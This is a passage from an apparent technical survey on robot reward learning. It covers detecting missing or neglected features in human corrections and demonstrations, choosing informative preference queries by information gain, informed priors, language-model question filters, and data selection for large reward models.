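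Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, k is 7, λ is 1, and her push has a squared size of 5. If she pushes almost straight down, the smallest push with the same effect on height has a squared size nearly as large, say 4.5, and β̂ is 7. If she pushes sideways to move the mug away from herself and the arm dips a little, a light downward push with a squared size of 0.5 would have changed the height just as much, and β̂ is only 0.78.

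To find out which values of β̂ count as low, the researchers had twelve more people each make a correction to a named feature. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot's list included that feature than when it didn't (p = 0.0017). The robot uses these data to compute a factor q between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that its features explain the push. It multiplies the step size of its usual update for corrections by q, so it ignores the push if q is 0.

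Twelve participants then corrected a robot in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, its final behaviour was closer to the target with this method than with a fixed β (p = 0.001). In the two where it had the feature, there was no difference (p = 0.9991), so the method's caution did not hinder ordinary learning. Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but did not think the robot completed the task better or understood them better.

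That is expected, because a robot that discounts a push avoids learning the wrong thing but still needs to learn the missing feature, for instance from feature traces.

### Clumsy input or a missing feature

A low β means only that the input looks close to random given the features on the list. A shaky hand, a confusing controller and a missing feature can all lower β, and a single demonstration is not enough to identify the cause. Bobu and colleagues add that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose, such as the exponential formula itself.

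Several demonstrations help distinguish clumsiness from a missing feature, because a clumsy person errs in different directions while a missing feature shifts every movement the same way. In the table task, combining all twelve demonstrations revealed the correct weights. In the first task about people's own bodies, combining them made the lowest values of β even more probable. But combining demonstrations does not fully separate the two causes. In the laptop task, two careless demonstrations out of twelve were enough to lower the most probable β from about 100 to about 1.

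With comparisons, a robot could also repeat questions. In the earlier example, the person seemed to choose the movement further from the laptop only 61 percent of the time. She would give the same answer to a repeated pair about 76 percent of the time, because the hidden feature has the same values both times. If noise were the only cause, her answers would agree only about 52 percent of the time. This assumes that she answers afresh rather than from memory.

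Adding features makes detection harder because the more a reward model can represent, the more likely it is that some setting of it explains the input. Bobu and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their approach. The only remedy they see is to collect more, and more varied, input until no wrong explanation fits all of it. Their tests used only a few features and simple movements.

### Features that received too little attention

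A learner can have a correctly defined feature and still give it the wrong weight because the person did not attend to it while demonstrating. For example, someone concentrating on keeping a coffee mug upright may carry it past a laptop at a different distance each time, even though she would be upset if coffee spilled on the laptop. An ordinary learner then gives little weight to distance from the laptop.

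Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this with a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. In place of a single β, they give each feature its own:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ))

A low βᵢ means that the demonstrations give little information about feature i. The formula contains only the product βᵢwᵢ, so a weight of 2 on the laptop feature with a β of 0.1 predicts exactly the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.2 with a β of 1. The first case describes a person who cares a lot about the laptop but was not paying attention to it, and the second describes a person who hardly cares. No number of demonstrations given in the same way can distinguish the two cases.

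The demonstrations can still show where the problem lies. A feature's values vary less across a person's demonstrations when she controls it carefully. The method therefore computes each feature's variance and checks whether it resembles that of a feature she attended to or one she didn't.

A feature's raw variance says little about whether the demonstrator attended to it, because features have different scales and some vary more than others regardless of what the person does. Merker and colleagues therefore build two reference distributions per feature. They simulate a demonstrator for every possible subset of features, with a high β for the features in the subset and zero for the rest, and generate 20 demonstrations from each. They draw ten of these at random, compute the variance of every feature, and repeat this 500 times. For each feature, the variances from demonstrators who attended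 to it form one distribution, and those from demonstrators who ignored it form the other. A chi-squared distribution fits both reasonably well.

### A posterior over neglected features

Suppose a person gives ten demonstrations and the robot has two features, uprightness and laptop distance. To keep the numbers simple, scale each feature so that its typical variance is 1 when people attend to it and 4 when they do not. If the reference distributions are scaled chi-squared distributions with nine degrees of freedom, an observed variance v favors "unattended" over "attended" by a factor of

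exp(3.375v) / 512

Uprightness has a variance of 1, which gives a factor of 0.057. Laptop distance has a variance of 2.5, which gives 9.0. The method treats the variances as independent, so the factors multiply. With all four possibilities equally likely beforehand:

| Unattended features | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.09 |
| Uprightness | 0.057 | 0.01 |
| Laptop distance | 9.0 | 0.85 |
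| Both | 0.51 | 0.05 |

The robot picks the most probable set, and so asks about the laptop.

Most objects on a table usually do not matter, but the distance to each will vary widely, so the robot would waste questions on them. The number of possible feature sets also doubles with every added feature. Merker and colleagues therefore start by giving a language model, GPT-5.2, a description of the task and asking about one feature at a time. They tell it to answer 1 only if a typical person would expect that ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and 0 if this is unclear. The method drops every feature that gets a 0. Going from eight features to four cuts the number of possible sets from 256 to 16. But a feature that matters to one person for unusual reasons will also get a 0, and the robot will then never ask her about it.

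The variance test can also miss underspecified features. Merker and colleagues point out that a feature can be underspecified because the training setup never varied it, for instance if the laptop is always out of reach. The feature would then have low variance, so the test would probably classify it as carefully controlled. Fisher information would detect this case because it depends on how much a feature varies.

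### Asking and refitting

Variance alone cannot show whether a person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it, so the robot tells her it is uncertain how to handle the laptop and requests new demonstrations that focus on the laptop. If she now keeps a consistent distance from it, she cares about it. If the distance still varies freely when she is thinking about it, she probably does not care.

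The robot then fits one set of weights to the old and new demonstrations together, but with different values of β. For the old ones, β is low for the laptop and high for everything else. For the new ones it is the other way round. In the gradient of the log-likelihood, the pull of a demonstration on wᵢ is

βᵢ(φᵢ(τ) − expected φᵢ)

so the old demonstrations have little say over the laptop's weight and the new ones little say over the rest. Without this adjustment, the scattered distances in the old demonstrations would keep pulling the laptop's weight towards zero.

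When the robot asks a person to show what to do around the laptop, she may keep the mug away just to be helpful, even if she doesn't mind it being close. The robot would then learn a preference she doesn't have. Merker and colleagues suggest a version in which the robot first asks whether the feature matters and requests demonstrations only if it does. The robot could also ask for comparisons that target the uncertain feature.

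In simulation, a robot arm carried coffee across a table. The simulation used four features: the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table, and the tilt of the cup. Each simulated person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two features, then up to five more that targeted the features the robot asked about. The researchers scored a learned reward by the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

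With one neglected feature, the method beat requests about random features in all four cases and came close to a version that was given the right feature. With two neglected features, it still beat random requests for all six pairs, though by varying amounts. The gain was limited when the neglected feature was height, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to be low anyway. Adding four irrelevant objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker) did not remove the advantage once the language model had filtered the list. These tests favor the method because the simulated people either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, just as in the simulations used to produce the reference distributions.

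### Twelve people and a Franka arm

Merker and colleagues then asked twelve people to teach a real Franka arm to carry a mug. Everyone heard the four goals in advance. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance to people and distance to the laptop, under three conditions:

- "Unguided": the robot simply asked for demonstrations.
- "Rollout": it first showed how it would currently do the task.
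- "Explanation": it named the feature it was uncertain about.

The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale where 1 equals the full range of true rewards among the test trajectories. The new demonstrations improved the reward by 0.021 with explanations, but worsened it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout (p < 0.001 for both differences).

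Most of this difference came from the refit. In the main comparison, only the explanation condition used separate values of β, because the robot knew what people had been told to focus on only in that condition. When the researchers removed the separate values, explanations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the other conditions did. When they used separate values in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly (p ≥ 0.183). So the study gives good evidence that a robot should treat targeted demonstrations differently, but only weak evidence that naming the feature leads people to give better ones.

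After an explanation, participants overwhelmingly reported emphasizing the feature it named, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified the feature the robot had trouble with. But they interpreted the explanations differently. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. Participants' average laptop distance varied more with explanations (standard deviation 0.137) than without guidance (0.062).

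The researchers also expected explanations to reduce workload and to be the most popular condition, but neither happened. Workload scores were 25.6 for explanations, 28.1 without guidance and 28.3 after a rollout (p = 0.48). Five people preferred explanations, five preferred rollouts and two preferred no guidance. Because the robot always named the correct feature, the study did not examine whether the variance test can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

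### When an object moves

A learned feature can also work in training and fail in a new setting. Suppose a robot learned to avoid a laptop that was always in the middle of the table, with a vase always in the corner. The network received the positions of the arm and both objects, but nothing in its training showed which of these the feature depends on. If the laptop moves, the feature may still mark the middle of the table as the area to avoid. When a person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position, the robot then estimates a low β̂, as if the feature were missing, and asks her to teach it again. If this happens every time something moves, the robot accumulates near-duplicate features that can pick up spurious correlations.

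Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add a check before the robot asks for input. The robot shifts the planned and corrected movements back to where the laptop stood in training and recomputes β̂ for each feature. If a feature now explains the correction, that feature is tied to the laptop, and the robot moves it with the laptop. If no feature explains the correction, one is missing.

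In the simulated example, both features were 0 on both movements at the laptop's new position, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the planned movement and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at 0 on both. The push had therefore reduced closeness to the laptop, so the robot moved the laptop feature to the new position.

This example had two objects and two features, and the researchers report no study with participants. The check assumes that the robot knows which object moved (otherwise it has to try several shifts) and that each push concerns one feature. It also cannot detect a feature that the robot learned incorrectly from the start due to too little training data.

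### Asking what should not matter

A robot can also fail because it responds to something the person considers irrelevant. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has only seen ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. This robot has a trained policy and no explicit reward, but the problem is still to determine which features its behaviour should depend on.

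Without help, people are bad at identifying the visual properties that cause a robot to fail. In a pilot study with a simulated arm, five participants watched failures and tried to do this, and none did better than chance.

The method therefore shows them a similar scene in which the robot would have succeeded. After a failure, the person demonstrates the task once. The program then edits the scene, changing the colors and shapes of objects or removing them, and looks for the smallest edit that makes the policy act as she did. If the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug, the program shows her that version and asks whether the material should matter. If she says no, the program copies her demonstration with every other material and trains the policy on the copies, so one demonstration can teach the robot to ignore a property such as material.

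In a study where 20 people each completed 12 tasks, participants identified the cause of a failure significantly more often when shown these contrasts than when shown only the failure (p < 0.001 in all three simulated environments). The benefit was largest in the environment with the most possible causes, which had 29 shapes and 81 colors.

Participants had more trouble with the second question, whether the property should matter. When the task did depend on the property, such as when the person wanted the blue object specifically, participants recognized this 79 percent of the time. In the other 21 percent, the program would train the robot to ignore something that mattered. The search is also limited to properties on a list and needs software that can edit them realistically, so the program can't show a contrasting example when the cause is not on the list, such as an object's location.

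## Choosing the next question to ask

When a robot detects that its weight on laptop distance is unreliable, it can ask a person to compare two movements, but most pairs it could show would provide little information. Active learning means choosing the questions whose answers should reduce uncertainty the most. For comparisons, the robot repeatedly draws samples of w from the current posterior, scores many candidate pairs of movements, shows the person the highest-scoring pair, and updates the posterior with her answer. The methods differ mainly in how they score a pair.

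### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, scored questions by volume removal. When the robot multiplies its prior by the likelihood of an answer, the total probability falls below one. The volume removed is the amount lost before the robot rescales the result. For a question Q, its expected value is

V(Q) = 1 − Σ P(q | Q)²

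where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and P(q | Q) is the probability of an answer averaged over the samples of w. With two possible answers, V is highest, at 0.5, when the robot considers both equally likely.

Sadigh and colleagues chose pairs by searching directly over the movements a simulated car could make, rather than picking from a fixed list. Their method found the right reward faster than methods that asked random questions or chose from ready-made ones, and they proved a limit on how many questions it needs.

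Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this score. If a robot shows the same movement twice, each answer has a probability of 0.5 under every w, so V reaches its maximum. But the robot learns nothing from the person's answer, because it halves the probability of every w and the rescaling doubles it again. The method works in practice because the search usually stops at some other local maximum.

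Even then, the two options can be nearly identical. In one of their examples, a robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one the person prefers. Volume removal splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would rule out half the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

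### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed to score questions by information gain instead:

I(Q) = H(q | Q) − average over w of H(q | Q, w)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For an answer with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and an answer that is certain has an entropy of 0. The term H(q | Q) measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will answer. The average that the formula subtracts measures the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, because she may be unsure of the answer herself. A question therefore scores highly when the robot can't predict her answer but she finds it easy to give one.

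Suppose only two weight vectors remain, w₁ and w₂, and they are equally likely.

| Question | P(A) under w₁ | P(A) under w₂ | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear choice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

In both rows the robot gives answer A an average probability of 0.5, so H(q | Q) is 1 bit and the volume removed is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. In the clear choice, a person with either set of weights gives her preferred answer 90 percent of the time. Her answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In the coin flip, her own uncertainty is also 1 bit, so the gain is 0. The posterior matches these gains, since an answer of "A" moves the odds between w₁ and w₂ from even to nine to one in the clear choice and leaves them even in the coin flip.

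Both scores use the same samples and take about the same amount of computation. Both look only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is generally intractable. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of candidate questions, choosing ln(1/ε) times as many questions one at a time gives at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence. Three times as many questions therefore guarantee about 95 percent of that information.

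### Results with simulated and real users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, a car, a robot that tosses capsules into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, they generated 500,000 pairs of random movements and 100 sets of true weights. They learned the weights faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, especially early on, though only slightly fewer than with random questions.

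Fifteen people then answered questions about the car and the tossing robot, and twelve about a real Fetch. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in mixed order, without knowing which method produced each one. They found the information gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). For the car and the tossing robot, they reported significantly more pairs they could not tell apart with volume removal. At the end, people compared the best movements under the two learned rewards and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison on the Fetch because planning the movements would have taken too long.

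Participants ranked the features by importance before the questions began, which the researchers hoped would make their answers more consistent. People who haven't thought about the features in advance may answer less consistently, and the predicted gains would then be too high. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how accurately the model describes people's choices.

### When to stop asking

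Every question takes some of the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q), measured in bits, from the question's information gain. They prove that the robot should stop asking when no question has a gain greater than its cost. The cost can also reflect how hard a question is to interpret. In their simulations, it was lower for pairs in which one feature differed much more than the others. An engineer still has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, and the researchers set this value by tuning it on simulated users.

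The rule accounts only for uncertainty about the weights of the listed features, so a robot without a feature for distance to the person could stop asking questions as soon as it was certain of a weight for the laptop feature, even if that weight was far too high.

Some uncertainty about the weights is also harmless. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, point out that different weights can lead to the same best behaviour. If a desk allows only two routes for the mug, the robot only needs to know which route the person's weights favour, and narrowing the weights further won't change its behaviour. Wilde and colleagues therefore choose questions that reduce the largest possible error in the resulting behaviour. Which uncertainty is harmless depends on the setting, because on a desk with more routes, a difference in weights that the robot had ignored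 could change the best route.

### Informative but unrealistic questions

Information gain tends to rise with the size of the feature difference. If the candidate reward weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a pair that differs by (1, −1) gives 0.16 bits and a pair that differs by (4, −4) gives 0.87, because almost anyone can answer correctly when the difference is that large. Searching for the most informative pair can therefore lead to extreme movements.

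In Katz and colleagues' driving simulator, information gain produced a pair in which the blue car repeatedly crashed into the red car in one option and left the road and drove backwards in the other. The answer would help weigh collisions against staying in lane but would reveal little about how the person likes to drive.

Their remedy is to choose two sets of weights instead of two paths. From the posterior samples, the program picks the pair wᵢ and wⱼ with the highest value of

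p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ |wᵢ − wⱼ|

The product favors weights that are plausible given the answers so far. The distance favors weights that differ enough to produce distinguishable paths, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The program then plans the best path for each set of weights and shows the person both paths. So each path is one that somebody with plausible preferences would want the car to take.

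This rule doesn't calculate how much the robot would learn from the answer. Two very different sets of weights can also have the same best path, as Wilde and colleagues observed, and the person would then see two identical options. Katz and colleagues used the rule for all 15 drivers, so their study can't show whether the robot learned more or less from the realistic questions than it would have from questions chosen by information gain.

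A rule that shows only good driving also keeps bad driving out of the data. This does little harm if the features are correct, because a weight on collision avoidance learned from two decent paths also determines the penalty for a crash. But a learned feature may behave differently on movements that nobody has compared, as the feeding robot's reward did when the spoon was behind the person's head.

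### Why reward models need bad examples

Tian and colleagues argue that robot researchers should deliberately collect and release recordings of failed, clumsy and dangerous behaviour. To test the benefit, they added such examples to the prompt of the GPT-5-based reward model, without retraining it, and measured how often it ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did.

Written descriptions of common failures made little or no difference to accuracy. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects, where a failure is easy to see. The videos were not enough for pouring and tool use, but accuracy on those tasks rose by about 10 percent when the examples also included a score for every moment, which showed the model where an attempt had gone wrong.

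People had scored only whole attempts, so the researchers had to construct the moment-by-moment scores. The model scored each pair of videos ten times. The researchers kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human choice and used the rejected attempt's scores as the example. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the improvement on a new task may be smaller.

Tian and colleagues argue that a reward model trained only on successes gives no basis for estimating how often it wrongly approves of a failure, because its training data contain no failures. This is their reply to the objection that collecting failures is too costly and that reward models need better uncertainty estimates instead. The same problem limits active learning, because a robot can ask only about movements in its candidate set and has no reason to ask about a kind of failure if its reward model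 is confidently wrong about it.

Comparing a crash with an ordinary drive can be useful because the person can answer easily and the answer puts the crash in the data. But a robot that treats its features as correct can already predict the answer, so the information gain is close to zero and the robot will not ask. Engineers therefore have to add some of these comparisons on purpose. They don't need to crash real robots, since Tian and colleagues mainly want researchers to stop discarding failures that already occur during operation and debugging, and recommend simulated failures as a supplement.

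### A prior that knows what the demonstrations missed

A question's information gain depends on the robot's starting posterior. Palan and colleagues began with demonstrations so that the first questions would reflect what the person wants. But if the person paid no attention to the laptop while demonstrating, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong laptop weight, and the robot will have little reason to ask about that weight.

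In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) correct the posterior before asking the first question. Their method sorts features into well-taught, underspecified and irrelevant. It finds underspecified features with the variance test from the team's earlier work. To find irrelevant features, it asks GPT-5.2 about each feature ten times and takes the majority answer.

The robot then samples from the posterior after the demonstrations and fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, to the samples. The corrected prior, which Merker and colleagues call the informed prior, is

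P(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − m)ᵀ Λ (w − m))

The vector m contains the new means. The matrix Λ contains the new precisions, where a precision is one over a variance and so is large when the robot is confident. The method sets them separately for each group:

- For well-taught features, it keeps the means and covariances from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, it sets the precision to zero, which makes the prior flat. Only the limit of 1 on the length of w restricts these weights.
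- For irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero and the precision to cλ₀. Here λ₀ is the median precision of the well-taught features, and c is the share of GPT-5.2's ten answers that called the feature irrelevant.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, with a standard deviation after each mean. Nine of the ten answers were that the distance to an apple is irrelevant.

| Feature | Group | After the demonstrations | Informed prior |
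|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | Well-taught | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to laptop | Underspecified | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Flat, roughly −0.7 to 0.7 |
| Distance to apple | Irrelevant | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

The robot then chooses questions by ordinary information gain, and the new prior makes it favor questions about the laptop. We can roughly estimate the strength of this effect by replacing each distribution of the laptop weight with two equally likely values, one standard deviation either side of its mean. Before the correction, these values are 0.0 and 0.2, and a comparison in which only laptop distance differs, by one unit, gives 0.0018 bits. After the correction, they are about −0.4 and 0.4, and the same comparison gives 0.028 bits, about 16 times as much.

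### Gains over standard active learning

Merker and colleagues tested the prior on the coffee task from their earlier simulations and on a second task, in which a robot arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. Each task had four relevant features, and the simulated demonstrators again ignored one or two of them, giving 20 combinations across the two tasks. The researchers scored the learned rewards as in the earlier simulations.

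Averaged over all 20 combinations, the informed prior scored 13.0 percent higher than standard active learning after 5 questions and 11.3 percent higher after 10. The largest difference, 30.8 percent, appeared after 4 questions in the utensil task, when the demonstrator had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at her.

Several controls help explain the gain. A prior that only moved the irrelevant weights towards zero beat standard active learning but not the full method. Much of the benefit therefore comes from discarding what the demonstrations implied about the neglected features. Using the Gaussian without the corrections made things worse. When the robot kept the old posterior but chose questions only for their information about the underspecified weights, learning was also slower than with the informed prior, so asking about the right weights is not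 enough if the posterior still reflects the misleading demonstrations.

Errors in the variance test also affect the method. If the test classifies a well-taught feature as underspecified, the robot discards a good estimate and starts with a mean weight of zero on a feature that matters. Its reward is then worse until the answers to its questions replace the lost information.

Merker and colleagues also had a real Franka arm carry a knife past a stove and a cat after learning from ten comparisons in simulation. When the original demonstrations had not accounted for the cat, the arm carried the knife noticeably closer to the cat with standard active learning than with the informed prior.

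### Telling the person what to look at

The method can also introduce each set of comparisons with an explanation. It names the feature that the robot is uncertain about and asks the person to focus on it when she compares the two movements. The robot then interprets her answers differently. With d as the feature difference, the probability that she chooses A is

P(A) = σ(Σ βᵢ wᵢ dᵢ)

Without an explanation, every feature has the same β. An explanation leaves β unchanged for the underspecified features and sets it to zero for all others, as if she ignored them completely. Her answer then provides no information if the two movements tilt the mug differently but keep the same distance from the laptop.

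Using these explanations for too long can make the learned reward worse. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the score rose over the first few questions and then fell. This happened because answers about the laptop alone show that the person wants distance from it, but not how much tilt she would accept to get that distance.

Suppose her true weights are 0.8 for uprightness and 0.6 for laptop distance. The robot's initial estimates are about 0.8 and 0. She keeps choosing the movement further from the laptop, and each answer pushes the laptop weight up. Since the length of w cannot exceed 1, if the laptop weight reaches 0.8, the uprightness weight can be at most 0.6. The robot would then tilt the mug too readily to keep it away from the laptop. An ordinary comparison between a level mug near the laptop and a tilted mug far away would correct this, but the robot has told her to ignore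 the tilt.

With two neglected features, the explanations did not cause this decline, perhaps because the person's answers still show how she trades those two features against each other. In every setting, standard active learning levelled off at a lower score with explanations than without them. The answers contained no evidence about the irrelevant features, so the false weights from the demonstrations remained.

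Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot resolves the neglected features, but they haven't tested when to do it. Since explanations help most with the early questions, an engineer could start with them and switch to ordinary comparisons once the weight on the laptop feature stops changing much.

### The study with twelve people

Twelve people answered questions about the coffee task in four conditions, with or without the informed prior and with or without explanations. In each condition, they answered ten questions after demonstrations that neglected the laptop and ten after demonstrations that neglected the person. The demonstrations were computer-generated and the same for everyone.

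Both parts of the method improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and together they helped more than expected from their separate effects (p = 0.002). The informed prior and the explanations did about equally well on their own. The decline seen in the simulations did not cancel out the benefit of explanations within the first ten questions, and the study doesn't show what would happen after that.

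The explanations made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026). They also lowered the workload score from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. But people did not significantly prefer the conditions with explanations (p = 0.231). One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

In every condition, the researchers gave the robot the true partition of the features, so the study shows what the informed prior and the explanations can do after a perfect diagnosis. It does not evaluate the variance test or GPT-5.2's judgments of relevance. The participants also taught four goals that the researchers gave them, rather than their own preferences. The researchers showed them three good movements and scored the result against a fixed reward.

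Merker and colleagues compared these participants with those of their earlier study, in which people responded to explanations by guiding the arm again. Physical demand was lower for comparisons (3.8 against 31.7, p = 0.002), but overall workload did not differ significantly (p = 0.205). Participants made the comparisons on a screen because arbitrary movements are unsafe on a real arm. A safety filter would have removed the unsafe movements, but the researchers cite Tian and colleagues' finding that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour rate bad behaviour too favourably.

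### A language model that filters questions

In Merker and colleagues' method, a language model judges features. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, also use one to judge questions. MAPLE's reward is a weighted sum of named concepts, such as safety, speed and scenery for a driving route. A person first describes what she wants in ordinary language, and the language model proposes several sets of weights. The prior is

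P(w) ∝ exp(−b × average distance from w to the proposals)

where b expresses how far to trust the language model. Comparisons then update this prior through the usual Bradley-Terry likelihood.

To choose a question, MAPLE ranks the candidate pairs by a score and goes down the list. For each pair, the language model judges whether the person could answer the question, based on what they said about earlier questions they found difficult. MAPLE asks the first question judged answerable, or the top-ranked one if none of the top K is.

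The score is the average over w of 1 − max(P(A), P(B)), which measures how unsure the person would be about the answer. In the earlier example, it gives 0.1 to the clear choice and 0.5 to the coin flip, so it ranks the useless question first. The filter then has to remove many questions that information gain would not have ranked highly.

This effect appeared in tests on a road map with simulated drivers, who could answer 64 percent of all possible questions but only 43 percent of those with the highest scores. Filtering with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from 2024, raised this to 58 percent, still lower than for random questions. MAPLE with the filter nevertheless learned the fastest of the methods tested, so the questions the drivers did answer must have been more informative than random ones. The filter works with any score, and combining it with information gain would be a natural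 next step.

The filter's success rate follows from three numbers. Let a be the share of answerable questions near the top of the ranking, y₁ the chance that the language model accepts an answerable question, and y₀ the chance that it rejects an unanswerable one. If the list is long enough, the share of chosen questions that the person can answer is

a y₁ / (a y₁ + (1 − a)(1 − y₀))

With a = 0.43, y₁ = 0.72 and y₀ = 0.62, this is 0.59, close to the observed 0.58. The filter helps only if y₀ + y₁ is greater than 1. For Mistral-7B, a small language model, the sum was only 0.95 on the road map, so filtering with it would have been worse than not filtering. In a second environment, a simulated household robot, so few of the top-ranked questions were answerable that the filter added only two or three answers over 30 questions.

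The prior from language had a larger effect. In the household environment, after five answers to random questions, MAPLE with Mistral-7B predicted 92 percent of new comparisons correctly, compared with 82 percent for Bayesian REX, which did not use language. But a language model can also supply a harmful prior. With GPT-4o-mini, the robot's behaviour scored 3.90 worse than the best possible behaviour, compared with 1.40 worse for Bayesian REX, because the language model had badly misread some of the instructions.

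All the people in these tests were simulated, and a formula determined which questions they could answer. A question was too hard if its two movements were too similar in the concepts that mattered most to the simulated person. Real people also find questions hard for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar situation or a long video, and a language model might be more useful for recognizing those.

### Uncertainty about the features themselves

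The scores above average over many possible weights but hold the feature functions fixed, which is a problem when a feature is badly defined. For the real arm with the knife, Merker and colleagues had defined the stove feature as the distance to the centre of the cooktop. The stove is large, so the arm could pass close to its edge while the feature still recorded a safe distance. More questions about the weight wouldn't help, because every candidate w uses the same measurement.

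*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) relaxes part of this assumption by modelling the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. This lets the robot represent uncertainty about the shape of the reward as well as the weights. For example, it could learn that distance from the laptop stops mattering beyond half a metre. But the inputs are still hand-written features, as Katz and colleagues point out, so the robot cannot represent uncertainty about how to measure distance.

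Another approach is to train several copies of a feature function, each from different starting values or on a different part of the data and each with its own weights. Copy k predicts that the person will choose A with probability

pₖ = σ(wₖ · (φₖ(A) − φₖ(B)))

and the information gain is H(average of pₖ) − average of H(pₖ). This is the earlier formula, with copies in place of sampled weights.

Suppose one copy has learned straight-line distance to the laptop, another has learned horizontal distance, and the robot knows that the weight is 5 per metre. In option A of a possible question, the mug is 0.5 metres directly above the laptop. In option B, it is 0.3 metres to the side, at the laptop's height. The straight-line copy computes distances of 0.5 and 0.3 metres, so it predicts A with probability 0.73. The horizontal copy computes 0 and 0.3 metres, so it predicts A with probability 0.18.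 The information gain is about 0.23 bits, and an answer of "B" would make the horizontal copy about three times as likely as the straight-line copy. A method that accounts only for uncertainty about the weight would score this question at zero.

An engineer should measure disagreement between the copies' predictions rather than their feature values, because two copies can learn different features and still give every movement the same reward.

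Copies trained on the same data can also share a mistake. In the feeding task, every copy might learn signed distance instead of distance, and they would all give a spoon behind the head a very high score. Agreement among copies is therefore only weak evidence that a feature is correct, especially for behaviour outside the training data.

Existing experiments have tested similar approaches, but not quite this one. Bobu and colleagues' method for learning concepts from yes-or-no labels used the uncertainty of a feature function to choose some of the questions, but it relied on a single network and looked for outputs near 0.5. Such an output can mean either that the scene is a borderline case, on which the person would also hesitate, or that the network hasn't learned the answer. Several copies of the network could distinguish these cases, because they would all give about 0.5 for a borderline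 scene but a mix of high and low values for an unfamiliar one. For large neural reward models, researchers more often measure uncertainty from the network's embeddings of the answers.

Katz and colleagues trained their driving feature many times for each person, so they had the copies that this approach needs. But they had already chosen all the questions using the hand-written features alone, and they used the copies only to predict answers. To choose questions based on where the copies disagreed, they would have had to retrain the networks after every answer, or every few answers, while the driver waited.

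## Selecting preference data for large reward models

Retraining several copies of a feature after every answer is slow even for a network with 100 hidden units. A reward model for text can have billions of parameters, so researchers usually hold most of them fixed and track uncertainty about a small part, often the final layer. That layer's weights w multiply an embedding φ(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y.

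### Thousands of features without names

An embedding often has several thousand entries, and LoRe's frozen reward model produces 4,096. Each comparison gives information about w in only one direction, the feature difference d between the two answers. After 1,000 comparisons, there is still no information about w in at least 3,096 directions, so its estimate in those directions depends entirely on the prior.

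The entries of an embedding also have no names. A person can answer a robot's question about a laptop, but nobody could answer a question about entry 2,017. A program can plan robot movements whose features differ in a chosen way, but it can't easily write answers that do. It has to pick from a pool of answers that language models have already written. It usually picks a batch at a time, because refitting after every label would take too long.

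### Experimental design on the last layer

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the last hidden layer as a list of features and borrow from experimental design, the branch of statistics that decides which measurements to take. Their program needs the feature difference d of every candidate pair and the current model's predicted probability p for each answer. It scores a batch C by the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the answers would fix the weights:

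S(C) = det(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ)

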